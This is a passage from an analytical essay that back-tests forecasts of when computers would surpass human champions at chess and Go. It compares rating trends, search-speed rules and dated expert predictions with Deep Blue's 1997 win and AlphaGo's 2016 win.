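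Programmers predicted better than players, mainly because more of them named a year and some of those years were close. Their advantage was small, and Thompson, Schaeffer and Levy, all experts on the machines, expected the champion to hold off computers for longer than he did. A forecaster in 1981 or 1989 who knew none of these people would have done better to use the median answer of a mixed group, which was 2000 in both years, than to trust the confident individuals.

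## Chess: what ratings and search speed implied

A forecaster in 1990 could extrapolate from two series of measurements, the ratings of the best programs and the number of positions they examined per second. The back-tests below use only information available before Deep Blue's 1997 match.

### The rating trend

MacHack VI, written at MIT in the mid-1960s, was the first program to play like an average tournament player (a rating of about 1500). Hsu and colleagues give most of the later milestones. The figure for Hitech comes from a magazine report, *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*.

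| Year | Program | Rating | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | MacHack VI | About 1500 | – |
| 1979 | Northwestern University's Chess series | 2000 | 42 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 | 50 |
| 1988 | Hitech | 2405 | 41 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 | 74 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2860 or 2960 | 44 or 58 |

Deep Blue never had an official rating. Its score of 3½ out of 6 against Kasparov corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points, so any estimate of its rating depends on the rating used for Kasparov.

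Between 1967 and 1990 the best program gained 1,052 points, or 46 a year. Longer series have similar slopes. A chart in Moravec (1998), in *Agony to ecstasy*, climbs from 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997, also about 46 points a year. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, puts the gain at around 50 a year over four decades. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found 38 a year from 1957 to 2019. (Their first author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not the Ken Thompson who built Belle.)

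Kasparov's rating in 1990 was 2800. Deep Thought was 248 points behind, so if it gained 50 points a year it would draw level in 1995. But Deep Thought's rating came from the US Chess Federation and Kasparov's from the international federation, and Regan notes that the two scales had drifted apart. Hsu and colleagues described a level of 3400 as 500 points above Kasparov's record, so they must have taken the record as 2900, presumably its American equivalent. With that figure, the gap is 348 points and Deep Thought would draw level in 1997, two years later.

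The starting rating is also debatable. Deep Thought's 2552 included games by slower versions, and its results after August 1988, when it reached full speed, corresponded to a rating above 2600. Starting from 2600 makes both dates a year earlier, while assuming a gain of 40 points a year instead of 50 makes them one or two years later. All these combinations give dates between 1994 and 1999. The gain of 74 points a year in the latest two years of the series, which would give 1993 or 1995, comes from too short a period to rely on. Deep Thought had played only ten tournament games against grandmasters, scoring 50 per cent, which leaves an uncertainty of around 100 points either way, as much as the programs gained in two years.

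L. Stephen Coles published a forecast of this kind before the match, in *Computer Chess*, written for Dr. Dobb's in 1993. He projected that machines would gain 40 rating points a year and the best people two, with the lines meeting in 1997 at about 2820. His tolerance of ten points was far too small. His fitted line also ran about 100 points above the best machine of the day, Deep Thought II, which was rated just over 2550. A line with the same slope drawn through that machine's actual rating would have met the human line in 2000. Forecasters often have to choose between fitting a line to all the data and starting it from the latest point, and here the choice changed the predicted date by three years.

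Coles abandoned his trend line's date of 1997 and decided that the champion might lose in 1994, because IBM was planning a machine with 1,000 processors for the end of 1993. Levy had also abandoned a good trend line in 1989, but he chose a later date than it implied.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also compared ratings. In a February 1993 column, reprinted in *The virtual book revisited* (Kurzweil, 2024), he recalled predicting in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* that a computer would be world champion by the end of the decade. He gave the ratings at that time as 2400 for Hitech and 2800 for the champion. The column gives no yearly gain, but at 50 points a year the gap would close in 1998. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* attributed that date to the book in 1999, after the match. The 1993 wording is safer for scoring because it predates the result. The prediction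 was right if read as a deadline of 2000.

Kurzweil's figures contained two mistakes that nearly cancelled out. Deep Thought was already 150 points stronger than Hitech, and his figure of 2800 was about 100 points too low for comparison with an American rating. His gap of 400 points was therefore close to the true gap of about 350.

A machine can first win a match against the champion before or after its rating reaches the champion's, even if the date of that crossing is measured perfectly. If no games are drawn, a machine rated level with the champion has about a 34 per cent chance of winning a six-game match, because a 3–3 tie is also likely. A machine rated 100 points lower has about a 13 per cent chance. The date of the first win therefore depends partly on how often the champion agrees to play, and IBM got two matches in fifteen months.

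### What an extra ply costs and what it is worth

A chess program searches ahead one ply, or one side's move, at a time. It lists its own moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and continues to some depth, where it scores each position. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so searching one ply deeper would mean examining about 38 times as many positions.

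A method called alpha-beta pruning reduces this factor to about six. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It tries a second move and finds that the first reply it checks wins a knight for the opponent. The second move is worse than the first whatever the other 37 replies do, so the program skips them. If it tries strong moves first, it mostly has to try every move for one side but only one for the other. Searching two plies deeper then multiplies the work by 38 instead of 38 × 38, so each ply multiplies it by √38, or about 6.2. *A short history of computer chess* gives a slightly lower estimate of five.

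In the 1970s Ken Thompson measured what a ply was worth by having versions of Belle play each other at different search depths. Each extra ply added about 200 rating points between 1400 and 2000. Together with the factor of six, this gives a rule for a machine that becomes *s* times faster:

rating gain = 200 × ln *s* / ln 6.

Doubling the speed adds 77 points, and a tenfold increase adds 257.

The Deep Thought team used this relation in 1990 to forecast a rating of 3400 for its next machine. It planned for the machine to search a billion positions a second, 1,333 times Deep Thought's 750,000. That speedup corresponds to 4.0 more plies and 800 more rating points, which would raise Deep Thought's 2600 to 3400. With a 500-point lead over Kasparov, the machine would have been expected to score about 95 per cent against him.

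### Why Deep Blue fell short of 3400

In 1997 Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, 267 times as many as Deep Thought, which was enough to search 3.1 plies deeper. At 200 points per ply, the rule predicts a gain of about 620 points and a rating of 3220. A machine with that rating should score 5.2 out of 6 against an opponent rated 2900. Deep Blue scored 3.5, which corresponds to a rating of about 2960.

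The forecast of 3400 was therefore 440 points too high. The machine had 480 chess processors instead of the planned 1,000, and its lower speed explains about 180 of those points. Speed does not explain the other 260.

Six games are a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. If Deep Blue had been 320 points stronger than Kasparov, and about one game in five had been drawn, it would have scored 3½ or less only about once in forty matches. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan wrote in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997) that Kasparov was poorly prepared and did not understand the machine's weaknesses. If so, Deep Blue was weaker than its score suggested, and the real shortfall was larger.

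The main problem was estimating how much each extra ply of search added to a program's rating. Ken Thompson's own tests had shown the gain shrinking above a rating of 2000 and beyond a depth of seven plies, and a later experiment with his colleague Joe Condon confirmed it. Both results were published in 1982. The tests also played versions of the same program against each other. The deeper version finds nearly everything the shallower one does and a bit more, an advantage it does not have over a person who thinks differently.

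Levy and Newborn tried to support the 200-point figure with history. They found that from 1978 to 1989, the best programs gained 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware allowed. Grace points out that if the extra plies explained the whole gain, better programming would have added almost nothing in those eleven years. Some of the 200 points probably came from better software.

Lower estimates were available before the match. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, puts the gain from each doubling of speed at about 40 points above 2500, or 103 points per ply. Coles also mentioned about 100 points per ply above master level. Robinson expected a hypothetical machine examining 3.75 billion positions a second, nearly four times the speed IBM was planning, to reach only about 3000. The same rule puts Deep Blue between 2870 and 2920, depending on whether the starting rating is 2552 or 2600.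 This predicts an almost even match, with Deep Blue scoring about three points out of six.

The actual result implies a gain of about 115 points per ply. Some of that gain came from chess knowledge the IBM team had added, so speed alone contributed less.

In the same year as the forecast of 3400, Hans Berliner and three colleagues published the opposite conclusion, that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. They had run many games between versions of their own program. Murray Campbell was an author of both papers. Regan places Deep Blue between the two projections. The forecast of 3400 was 440 points too high, but it was closer to the truth about whether a machine would win.

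### From speed to a date

The speed rule gives the speed a machine needs, but a forecaster still has to estimate when someone will build it. Deep Thought's rating of 2600 was 300 points below Kasparov's 2900. If each extra ply of search adds 200 points, closing that gap takes 1.5 plies, or about 15 times Deep Thought's speed; if each adds 100 points, it takes three plies, or 216 times the speed.

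The estimated growth rate of search speed depends heavily on the starting point. The 175-fold increase from the best programs of the late 1970s to Deep Thought, a decade later, is 68 per cent a year. But Belle, with its special-purpose hardware, already examined about 180,000 positions a second in the early 1980s. Measured from Belle in 1980, growth was only about 20 per cent a year.

| Value of a ply | Speed needed (positions a second) | Date at 68 per cent growth | Date at 20 per cent growth |
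|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 11 million | About 1994 | About 2004 |
| 100 points | 160 million | About 1999 | About 2019 |

The lower value of a ply gives a required speed of 160 million positions per second, close to Deep Blue's 200 million. But the predicted dates span 25 years. The rating trend was much more useful for predicting the date because it combined the growth in speed with its effect on play.

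Knowing what IBM was building narrowed the range. Hsu was designing a chip to examine at least three million moves a second, and the team intended to combine 1,000 of these chips. A forecaster who knew this in 1990 could have ignored both growth rates and estimated how late the machine would be and how far it would fall short of its planned speed. Even at a fifth of that speed, it would have been fast enough under either estimate of a ply's value. Allowing several years for delays, the forecaster would have arrived at a date in the middle or late 1990s.

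Moravec compared Deep Blue's speed with that of the human brain. His paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* estimates that the brain is equivalent to a computer running at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). Deep Blue's chess calculations were equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth as much. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took Deep Blue's win as support for his estimate. This is weak support, because he had no independent measurement of that fraction and could have adjusted it to fit a win at almost any speed. A forecaster who expected a win only when a machine reached the full 100 million MIPS would have been late by about five doublings, or five to ten years if speed doubled every one to two years.

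### Hardware, software and a smooth line

Exponential growth in speed can produce a straight line in ratings. If every sixfold increase in speed adds about the same number of points, and speed grows by about the same percentage each year, the rating rises by a roughly fixed amount each year. The line should bend if computers stop getting faster or if each extra ply adds fewer points, unless better software makes up the difference.

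Grace concluded that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress in chess, though the estimates were very noisy. The clearest evidence of software's contribution comes from running different programs on the same computers. In one such comparison, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program in 2006. When the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests in 2008 to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, the average program gained 120 points.

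Thompson and colleagues give hardware a much larger role. In their data, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 242 more rating points, and differences in computing power explain 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. But programs on faster computers also tended to be newer and better written, so the effect they estimate for computing power over sixty years includes many of the gains from software. Grace's tests on equal hardware are therefore better evidence of how much hardware and software each contributed.

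Better software could make up for considerably slower hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a modern program, would have matched Kasparov if run on an ordinary 1997 computer. The programs actually available for ordinary computers did not reach that level until about 2006. A forecast based on speed alone would miss such software improvements, but a rating trend reflects them.

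The Swedish ratings are the best test of how steady the trend was, because they are based on thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump in the list between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years and coincided with the new computers and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3.

Deep Blue was never on the Swedish list, which covers programs running on standard computers. The list's top programs gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007 and reached 2902 in 2006, so the best must have been near 2100 in 1990, about 450 points, or nine years, behind Deep Thought. Extending the list's trend from 1990 would have given a date around 2005, which is a good forecast for superiority on ordinary computers but eight years late for Deep Blue's 1997 match. A forecaster had to decide whether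 to predict when a machine that anyone could buy would surpass human experts, or when any machine would.

Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip, did not guarantee that machines' ratings would keep rising at a steady rate. Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, reports that doubling a machine's speed was once thought to add 50 points to its rating, but by 2014 the estimate was nearer 30. There may also be a ceiling on ratings. If a player rated 2800 can draw even one game in fifty against a machine, the machine's rating cannot go above about 3600. Neither effect mattered before 1997, because the champion was rated well below the level at which draws would limit a machine's rating.

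### Could anyone have trusted the trend in 1970 or 1980?

The next table repeats the calculation for earlier years. Each line runs from MacHack VI in 1967 through the latest milestone, except in the first row, where it starts from Moravec's figure of 800 for 1956. Up to 1988 the human level is 2785, Bobby Fischer's highest rating, and in 1990 it is Kasparov's 2800. The last column adds 100 points to allow for the American scale.

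| Latest data | Points per year | Crossing on the international figure | Crossing with 100 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 64 | 1987 | 1989 |
| 1979 | 42 | 1998 | 2000 |
| 1983 | 44 | 1996 | 1999 |
| 1988 | 43 | 1997 | 1999 |
| 1990 | 46 | 1995 | 1998 |

In the rows from 1979 onwards, every date is within three years of the 1997 match. The date in the first row is about ten years too early, and that row makes the data available in 1970 look better than they were. Moravec's chart did not yet exist, Fischer had not reached his peak, and, by Regan's account, the international federation did not adopt Elo ratings until 1971.

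MacHack's rating was also uncertain. In its first four tournaments, according to *Computers and Chess*, it won three games, drew three and lost twelve. Eighteen games determine a rating only to within about 170 points either way. Someone extrapolating in 1970 would have been fitting a line to two points, one of them a guess. Because MacHack's rating affects both the slope of that line and the remaining distance, the error in its rating alone spreads the crossing date from 1981 to 1997.

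By 1980 the best program's rating was based on more games, and the improvement had lasted for over a decade. Ken Thompson's experiments also gave a reason to expect further gains from faster machines. Regan's later analysis of the moves loosely supports the early ratings. It puts Chess 4.7 at 2120 in its 1978 match against Levy, with a margin of 490 points, and Deep Blue at 2850 in 1997, with a margin of 190. That is an average gain of 38 points a year.

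Search speed would have been almost no help for forecasting in 1980. A program rated 2000 that searched 4,000 positions a second needed 900 more points to reach 2900. It would have had to search 13 million positions a second if each extra ply added 200 points, or 40 billion if each added 100. The rule had to be extrapolated a long way, using a value per ply that Thompson had already seen falling, so the necessary speed could have been anywhere between those two figures.

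The rating trend was therefore usable about ten years before the speed rule, but forecasts based on it needed a wide margin of error. Even in the long series that Thompson and colleagues assembled, programs' ratings typically differed by about 180 points from the values fitted to computing power, equivalent to almost five years of progress at the average rate. A careful forecaster in 1980 could have given 1998 as the central date, with a margin of at least five years on either side and some chance that the trend would flatten first.

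## Go: predictions, playing ranks and AlphaGo

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, people who doubted that machines could match human thinking pointed to Go. That July, the New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut, a Go fan and astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, as saying it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. His point about the programs was fair, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than nineteen years later.

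A much better forecast appeared within a month. *Re: Computers and games* (Finney, 1997) noted that the odds on the Foresight Exchange, an online game for betting on future events, implied about a 60 per cent chance that a computer would become Go champion before 2020. If AlphaGo's match wins count as the championship, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.16.

Also in 1997, Darren Cook, a programmer who studied computer Go, asked people in the field when a program would reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a computer scientist who was just below that level, thought the answers were too optimistic. According to computer-go.info, he offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted. In December 2010 Tromp beat David Fotland's program, The Many Faces of Go, 4–0. In January 2012 he lost 3–1 to a stronger program, Zen (Ball, 2012, *Computers are very good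 at the game of Go*). Tromp's forecast was therefore right by about a year, though he was somewhat lucky that Zen's author had kept it out of the 2010 match.

David Levy, whose chess forecasts had varied so much, was too pessimistic about Go programs. In early 2016 he told HuffPost readers that he had correctly predicted no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. Since then he had been saying that programs would not reach champion level until about 2035. Strong players often explain a good position only by saying that one side has "better shape", and Levy did not see how programmers could use knowledge that players could not put into words. His argument held for hand-written programs, but AlphaGo's designers avoided the problem by training the program on players' moves, which the players did not have to explain.

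Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted in October 2007 that engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he calculated that two pruning methods together would cut the branching factor to about the fourth root of the number of legal moves. For 200 moves that is 3.8, less than the 6.2 that alpha-beta pruning alone gives in chess, so a machine as fast as Deep Blue could search twelve plies deep. Most of the computation would go into judging each final position, because working out which stones would survive might require searching up to a million further positions. Hsu therefore wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from better chips, another 100 from running hundreds of them together, and another 100 from ten years of Moore's law.

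AlphaGo beat Lee and then Ke Jie within Hsu's ten years, but by a different method from his. Hsu had also written that Monte Carlo techniques, which judge a position by playing out random games from it, would not play a significant role. *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a reply at the time, called them obviously the most promising direction, and AlphaGo used them. Hsu deserves credit for the date, though less than if his machine had won.

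### A forum poll and a show of hands

Go players predicted the next gain in rank well. In June 2011 a version of Zen reached 5 dan on KGS, a website where people and programs play each other and earn ranks. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a forum discussion, 30 people voted on how long a program would need to reach a steady 6 dan, and half chose "less than a year". A program first reached 6 dan nine months later. One player remarked in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) that many people had expected programs to enter the dan ranks and then stall, and that this had not happened.

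The same players did worse on the longer-range question. In March 2012 Althofer asked, in *Provocative Question*, when professionals would start to need a handicap against programs. One player guessed it would take ten years for a professional to lose an even game, but it took three and a half. Another thought programs would need a new approach to reach solid professional strength, because the existing ones did not understand Go. AlphaGo did bring a new approach, but the player had given no date. A year or two earlier, several programmers had told Althofer that their method would soon reach its limit. He had believed them, and was now unsure what to expect.

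Three months later, the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, with about 33 winners of its Turing Award due to attend. During a panel discussion, someone asked when computers would win at Go. Ken Thompson, the chess programmer, answered first. He recalled a computer chess championship around 1980 where, he said, everyone but him had been far too optimistic about beating the world champion. The moderator then asked for a show of hands, starting at 90 years and coming down in steps of ten. The audience laughed at the one man whose hand was still up at "less than ten years", but AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and four months later.

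Thompson's introduction probably made the answers later, and it was also wrong. The most common guess at that championship had been about 2000, three years late, and Thompson's own guess of more than twenty years was even less accurate.

The question was ambiguous, which weakens the show of hands as an example of failed expert judgement, though people often cite it as one. A hand raised at "90 years" could mean "about 90 years from now" or "at some point in the next 90 years", and on the second reading it was correct. Some people who raised a hand at ten years may have meant "within ten", then lowered it at "less than ten" because they took that to mean much sooner. Many never raised a hand, and few of those present worked on Go. The vote does show that hardly anyone was willing to back an early date in public just after an eminent colleague had warned against it.

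### From "maybe ten years" to the match in Seoul

The most quoted Go forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the two or three strongest programs. In *The Mystery of Go* (2014), Alan Levinovitz of *Wired* asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought ten years might be too optimistic. Two months later Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist who had doubted Deep Blue, told IEEE Spectrum (2014) that a program might plausibly beat the best players soon, though ten years earlier he had not expected it in his lifetime.

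When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016, many people said that experts had expected such a win to take another decade. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Toby Manning, who refereed the match, described this as the general feeling among Go players. AI researchers Francesca Rossi of IBM and Victoria Krakovna said much the same about their own field in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016).

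Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, disputed this account in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). He pointed out that nobody had properly surveyed expert opinion on Go, and that the claim rested on a few selected quotations. At a conference in early 2015, he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Brundage also found a 2011 forecast by Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, who had extended the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would surpass humans in four years. Brundage's examples are selected too, and he published Bowling's answer only after the Fan Hui result. They show that the experts disagreed, but not how many were on each side.

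The table compares the dated forecasts with AlphaGo's win over Lee in March 2016, unless the row names another event. Using the win over Ke Jie in May 2017 would reduce each positive error by a year and make Yamashita's forecast two years early.

| Made | Forecaster | Group | Forecast | Error (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From about 1994 | Levy | Programmer | About 2035 | +19 | About 1.9 |
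| 1997 | Hut | Neither | About 2097 | +81 | 5.26 |
| 1997 | Tromp | Player | No program beats him before 2011 | True | – |
| 2007 | Hsu | Programmer | By 2017 | True | – |
| 2011 | Yamashita | Programmer | 2015 | −1 | 0.80 |
| 2012 | Forum member | Player | Professional loses an even game, 2022 | +7 | 3.33 |
| 2014 | Coulom | Programmer | About 2024 | +8 | 5.00 |
| 2015 | Bowling | Programmer | By 2020 | True | – |

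Programmers' early forecasts for chess were mostly too optimistic, but among the Go forecasts only Yamashita's date, which he got from a trend line, was too early.

The forecasts for the Lee match were separate, and all were made after the Fan Hui result. Lee had heard that AlphaGo was strong and improving but told AFP, in *Game over?* (2016), "I am confident that I can win at least this time". Schaeffer said he would bet on Lee, comparing AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, though he thought it could win within a year or two. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 per cent chance. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo with Aja Huang, said only that his team would be very disappointed to lose.

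Members of the public also gave probabilities on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website, where 571 people answered *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016). They favoured AlphaGo from 9 February, a week after the question opened. Their final forecast of 98 per cent is worth little as a prediction, because the question stayed open until 12 March, by which time AlphaGo had won the first two games.

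One superforecaster, a generalist with a measured record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, gave AlphaGo an 8 per cent chance of winning, while others gave it 60 per cent or more. When another user on Good Judgment Open asked how much thought had gone into the number, the superforecaster estimated 45 to 75 minutes, listed several earlier questions on which the crowd had been wrong, and admitted that 8 per cent was partly a tactic to score well. The forecast's Brier score was 0.85. One bad forecast is weak evidence about superforecasters in general, but this one came from someone who had no particular knowledge of Go programs and was deliberately betting against the crowd.

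On Metaculus, 131 people answered Adrian (2015), *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. Their final forecast was 90 per cent, which gave a Brier score of 0.01. The question opened on 22 December 2015, five weeks before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, and closed on 1 March, so the final forecast reflects that news. The question was also easier than predicting who would win the match against Lee. If one game was enough, a forecaster who gave AlphaGo a 37 per cent chance in each game against Lee should have given it a 90 per cent chance of winning at least one of five, but only about a 27 per cent chance of winning the match.

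### Why faster computers did little for Go before 2006

A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces. Go stones are all alike, and a stone is worth something only if the opponent cannot eventually capture it. A group of stones survives if it can form two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, but this may depend on a single stone played many moves later. A typical position may contain more than ten groups whose survival is undecided, and the fate of one can affect others. A program that searched further ahead therefore reached more positions it could not judge.

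Early programmers tried to write down what good players know. Fotland gave The Many Faces of Go about 1,100 patterns, each with suggested moves, and some 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. With this knowledge, the program considered only five or ten of the roughly 200 legal moves in a turn. In 1997 Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". Faster processors had little effect on the programs' strength from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, so a forecaster could not have used computing speed to predict progress in Go during those years.

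A method called Monte Carlo tree search changed this in 2006. Schaeffer and two colleagues explained it in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*. To judge a move, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If it wins 73 per cent of the random games after move A and only 54 per cent after move B, A is probably better. The program doesn't have to judge unfinished positions, and it is easy to determine who won a finished game. After each random game it updates the winning percentages of the moves that led there, and it spends more time on the moves that look promising. In the end it usually plays the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games are better evidence than 7 in 10.

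Random games can run on many processors at once, so more computing power now meant stronger play. Grace estimated that, in the middle of the range, a program won about 65 per cent of its games against a copy with half the computing power, a gain of roughly 100 Elo points per doubling. The gain shrank as programs got stronger. In 2009 the program Fuego beat a top professional, Chou Chun-hsun, in an even game on a small nine-by-nine board.

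### Extending the rank trend

The simplest way to forecast when Go programs will match top professionals is to divide the best program's gap to them, in stones, by the number of stones programs gain each year. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Some of the evidence comes from the Ing challenges, in which the year's best program played trainee professionals with a handicap. Programs improved by slightly under a stone a year in these challenges, with a jump of four stones in one year and no gain over one three-year stretch.

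In 1997 the weak point of this calculation was the starting rank. Writers on computer Go have placed the best programs of the time at about 1 kyu. At the end of that year the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against 6-dan trainees who gave it 11 stones, which makes it 6 kyu by computer-go.info's method of converting handicap games into ranks. But around the same time the professional Janice Kim beat the best program after giving it 25 stones, which suggests 17 kyu. Many Faces lost even with 29 stones in August 1998, in a game that appears in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*. A program could seem much weaker when its opponent looked for its weaknesses instead of playing normally.

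On the scale of computer-go.info, a top-grade professional is equal to an amateur 9 dan, which is 9 stones above 1 kyu, 14 above 6 kyu and 25 above 17 kyu. A program that gained one stone a year from 1998 would reach that level in 2007, 2012 or 2023, depending on which of the three kyu ranks it started from. Hut's hundred years is far outside even this wide range, but the Foresight Exchange's odds fit it well. Anyone who trusted the trend in 1997 also had to assume that somebody would find a better method, because the existing programs could not make use of faster computers.

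By 2012 the starting rank was much more certain, because programs had played many games against people on KGS. Zen was ranked 5 dan in June. A 9-dan professional is 4 stones higher on computer-go.info's scale and 4.4 higher on the European federation's. In March Zen had beaten the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap, which suggests a similar gap. Such a handicap is worth about three and a half stones, because the first stone counts for only half. At one stone a year, programs would close a gap of fewer than five stones by 2017 or slightly earlier. That forecast is at most a year late for AlphaGo's win over Lee and about right for its win over Ke Jie.

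The result depends on which past gains are used to calculate the rate. Each row below starts from Zen's rank of 5 dan in mid-2012 and uses a gap of 4.4 stones.

| Evidence for the rate | Stones per year | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's average over three decades | 1.0 | Late 2016 |
| Zen from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 | 1.3 | Late 2015 |
| Zen from 3 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 | 0.7 | 2019 |
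| Handtalk at 6 kyu in 1997 to Zen against Takemiya in 2012 | 0.7 | 2018 |

The two Zen rows differ because Ball gives its 2009 rank as 1 dan and computer-go.info gives it as 3 dan. The sources may disagree because programs often had different ranks at different playing speeds. Zen, for example, reached 5 dan in fast games about six months before it did in slow ones.

Comparing amateur and professional ranks adds another year or two of uncertainty in each direction. KGS, American, European and Japanese amateur ranks differ somewhat. The games against Takemiya were fast, and at 61 he was no longer among the strongest 9-dan professionals.

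Some people looking back at this record believe a straight line would have pointed to about 2021, five years after AlphaGo's win. They could be right if the line is drawn in Elo points, because a stone is worth more Elo points at higher ranks. By the European federation's formula, the step from 1 dan to 2 dan is worth about 106 Elo points, while a one-stone step just below 9-dan professional is worth about 300. Zen gained 490 Elo points in the three years it took to rise from 1 dan to 5 dan, but the remaining 4.4 stones were worth 970. The projected crossing is in late 2015 if progress is measured in stones, but in 2018 if Zen's yearly gain in Elo points continues. At the average yearly Elo gain since Handtalk in 1997, it is in 2027.

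In 2012, the trend line in stones had better support than the one in Elo. Programs had gained roughly a stone a year since the beginner ranks, and each stone was worth about four times as many Elo points at 5 dan as at 20 kyu, so progress in Elo had been speeding up for decades. But the early ranks were partly guesswork, and a careful forecaster would have allowed for both scales. A fair forecast from the data would have been a central date of 2017 or 2018, with a reasonable chance of anything from 2015 to the mid-2020s.

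A forecaster who repeated the exercise in 2014 would have been more pessimistic. Professionals were still giving the best programs four stones, as Takemiya had two years before, and IEEE Spectrum's article noted that progress had slowed. At one stone a year from then, programs would have drawn level with professionals in late 2017. Coulom's forecast of ten years implies about a third of a stone a year, which is slower than any of the long-run rates but faster than progress in the previous two years. He seems to have given the recent slowdown more weight than the thirty years before it.

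### How far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 was not ahead of the 2012 line. DeepMind estimated that it was slightly stronger than Fan, a 2-dan professional, and that rank is about 7.3 dan on the European amateur scale. The line had reached 8.3 dan by then. AlphaGo surprised people because it was so much stronger than other programs.

By March 2016 the trend line had reached about 8.7, and Lee's rank corresponds to 9.4. Taken at face value, the 4–1 score puts AlphaGo about 240 Elo points above Lee, or a little less than one stone. That is roughly a stone and a half above the line, equal to a year and a half of normal progress. AlphaGo was a little over two years ahead if progress is measured from the disappointing level of 2014. Five games are too few for a precise estimate, but both figures are much smaller than the eight-year error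 in Coulom's prediction.

The trend was much less useful for predicting the Lee match. At one stone a year, AlphaGo would have gained less than half a stone in the five months after it played Fan and would still have been well behind Lee, but it gained two or three stones. Schaeffer's bet on the human was therefore reasonable for someone who had seen only the October games. Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud, computer Go researchers, noted in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* that Fan ranked only around 600th or 700th in the world. They added that DeepMind's engineers did not think the October version would have beaten Lee. The engineers said their current version was much stronger, and only they could test it.

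### Computing power, people and networks

Brundage argued that much of AlphaGo's lead over other programs came from the resources behind it. The strongest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, which are well suited to neural networks. He found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 processors, apart from one at Facebook that used 64 graphics chips. With 48 processors and a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Adding hardware alone raised its rating from about 2200 Elo points to well over 3000. Going from one graphics chip to 280 is about eight doublings, so the average gain was at least 100 points per doubling, much the same as for the older Monte Carlo programs.

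DeepMind's team was also unusually large, with 15 to 20 people on the project, while most of the leading programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone, were each the work of one or two people. Levy gave a similar reason for his own error, saying he had not considered that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would decide to work on Go. Forecasters could not tell from the progress of individuals and small university groups when a large company would join in, or how much difference it would make.

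AlphaGo's designers still needed a new method to use the hardware so well. They trained one neural network, the policy network, on about 30 million moves from games between strong players to suggest the few moves worth examining. They improved it by having it play against itself. From those games they trained a second network, the value network, to estimate who would win from a given position, a judgement that programmers had failed for decades to code by hand. The tree search combined both networks with random playouts.

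Brundage reported that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without its tree search, which is hard to explain by hardware alone. He also suggested that the large collection of human games might account for part of its strength, and that training by self-play alone would be more impressive. Grace notes that DeepMind trained the stronger version it announced in October 2017 this way. The method therefore did not depend on human games, although they had helped DeepMind get started.

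In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, which also used neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan on KGS. If it had then improved by one stone a year, it would have caught up with the top professionals in about mid-2018. This rough comparison suggests that DeepMind's people and computers brought the date forward by perhaps two years.

### Warnings before January 2016

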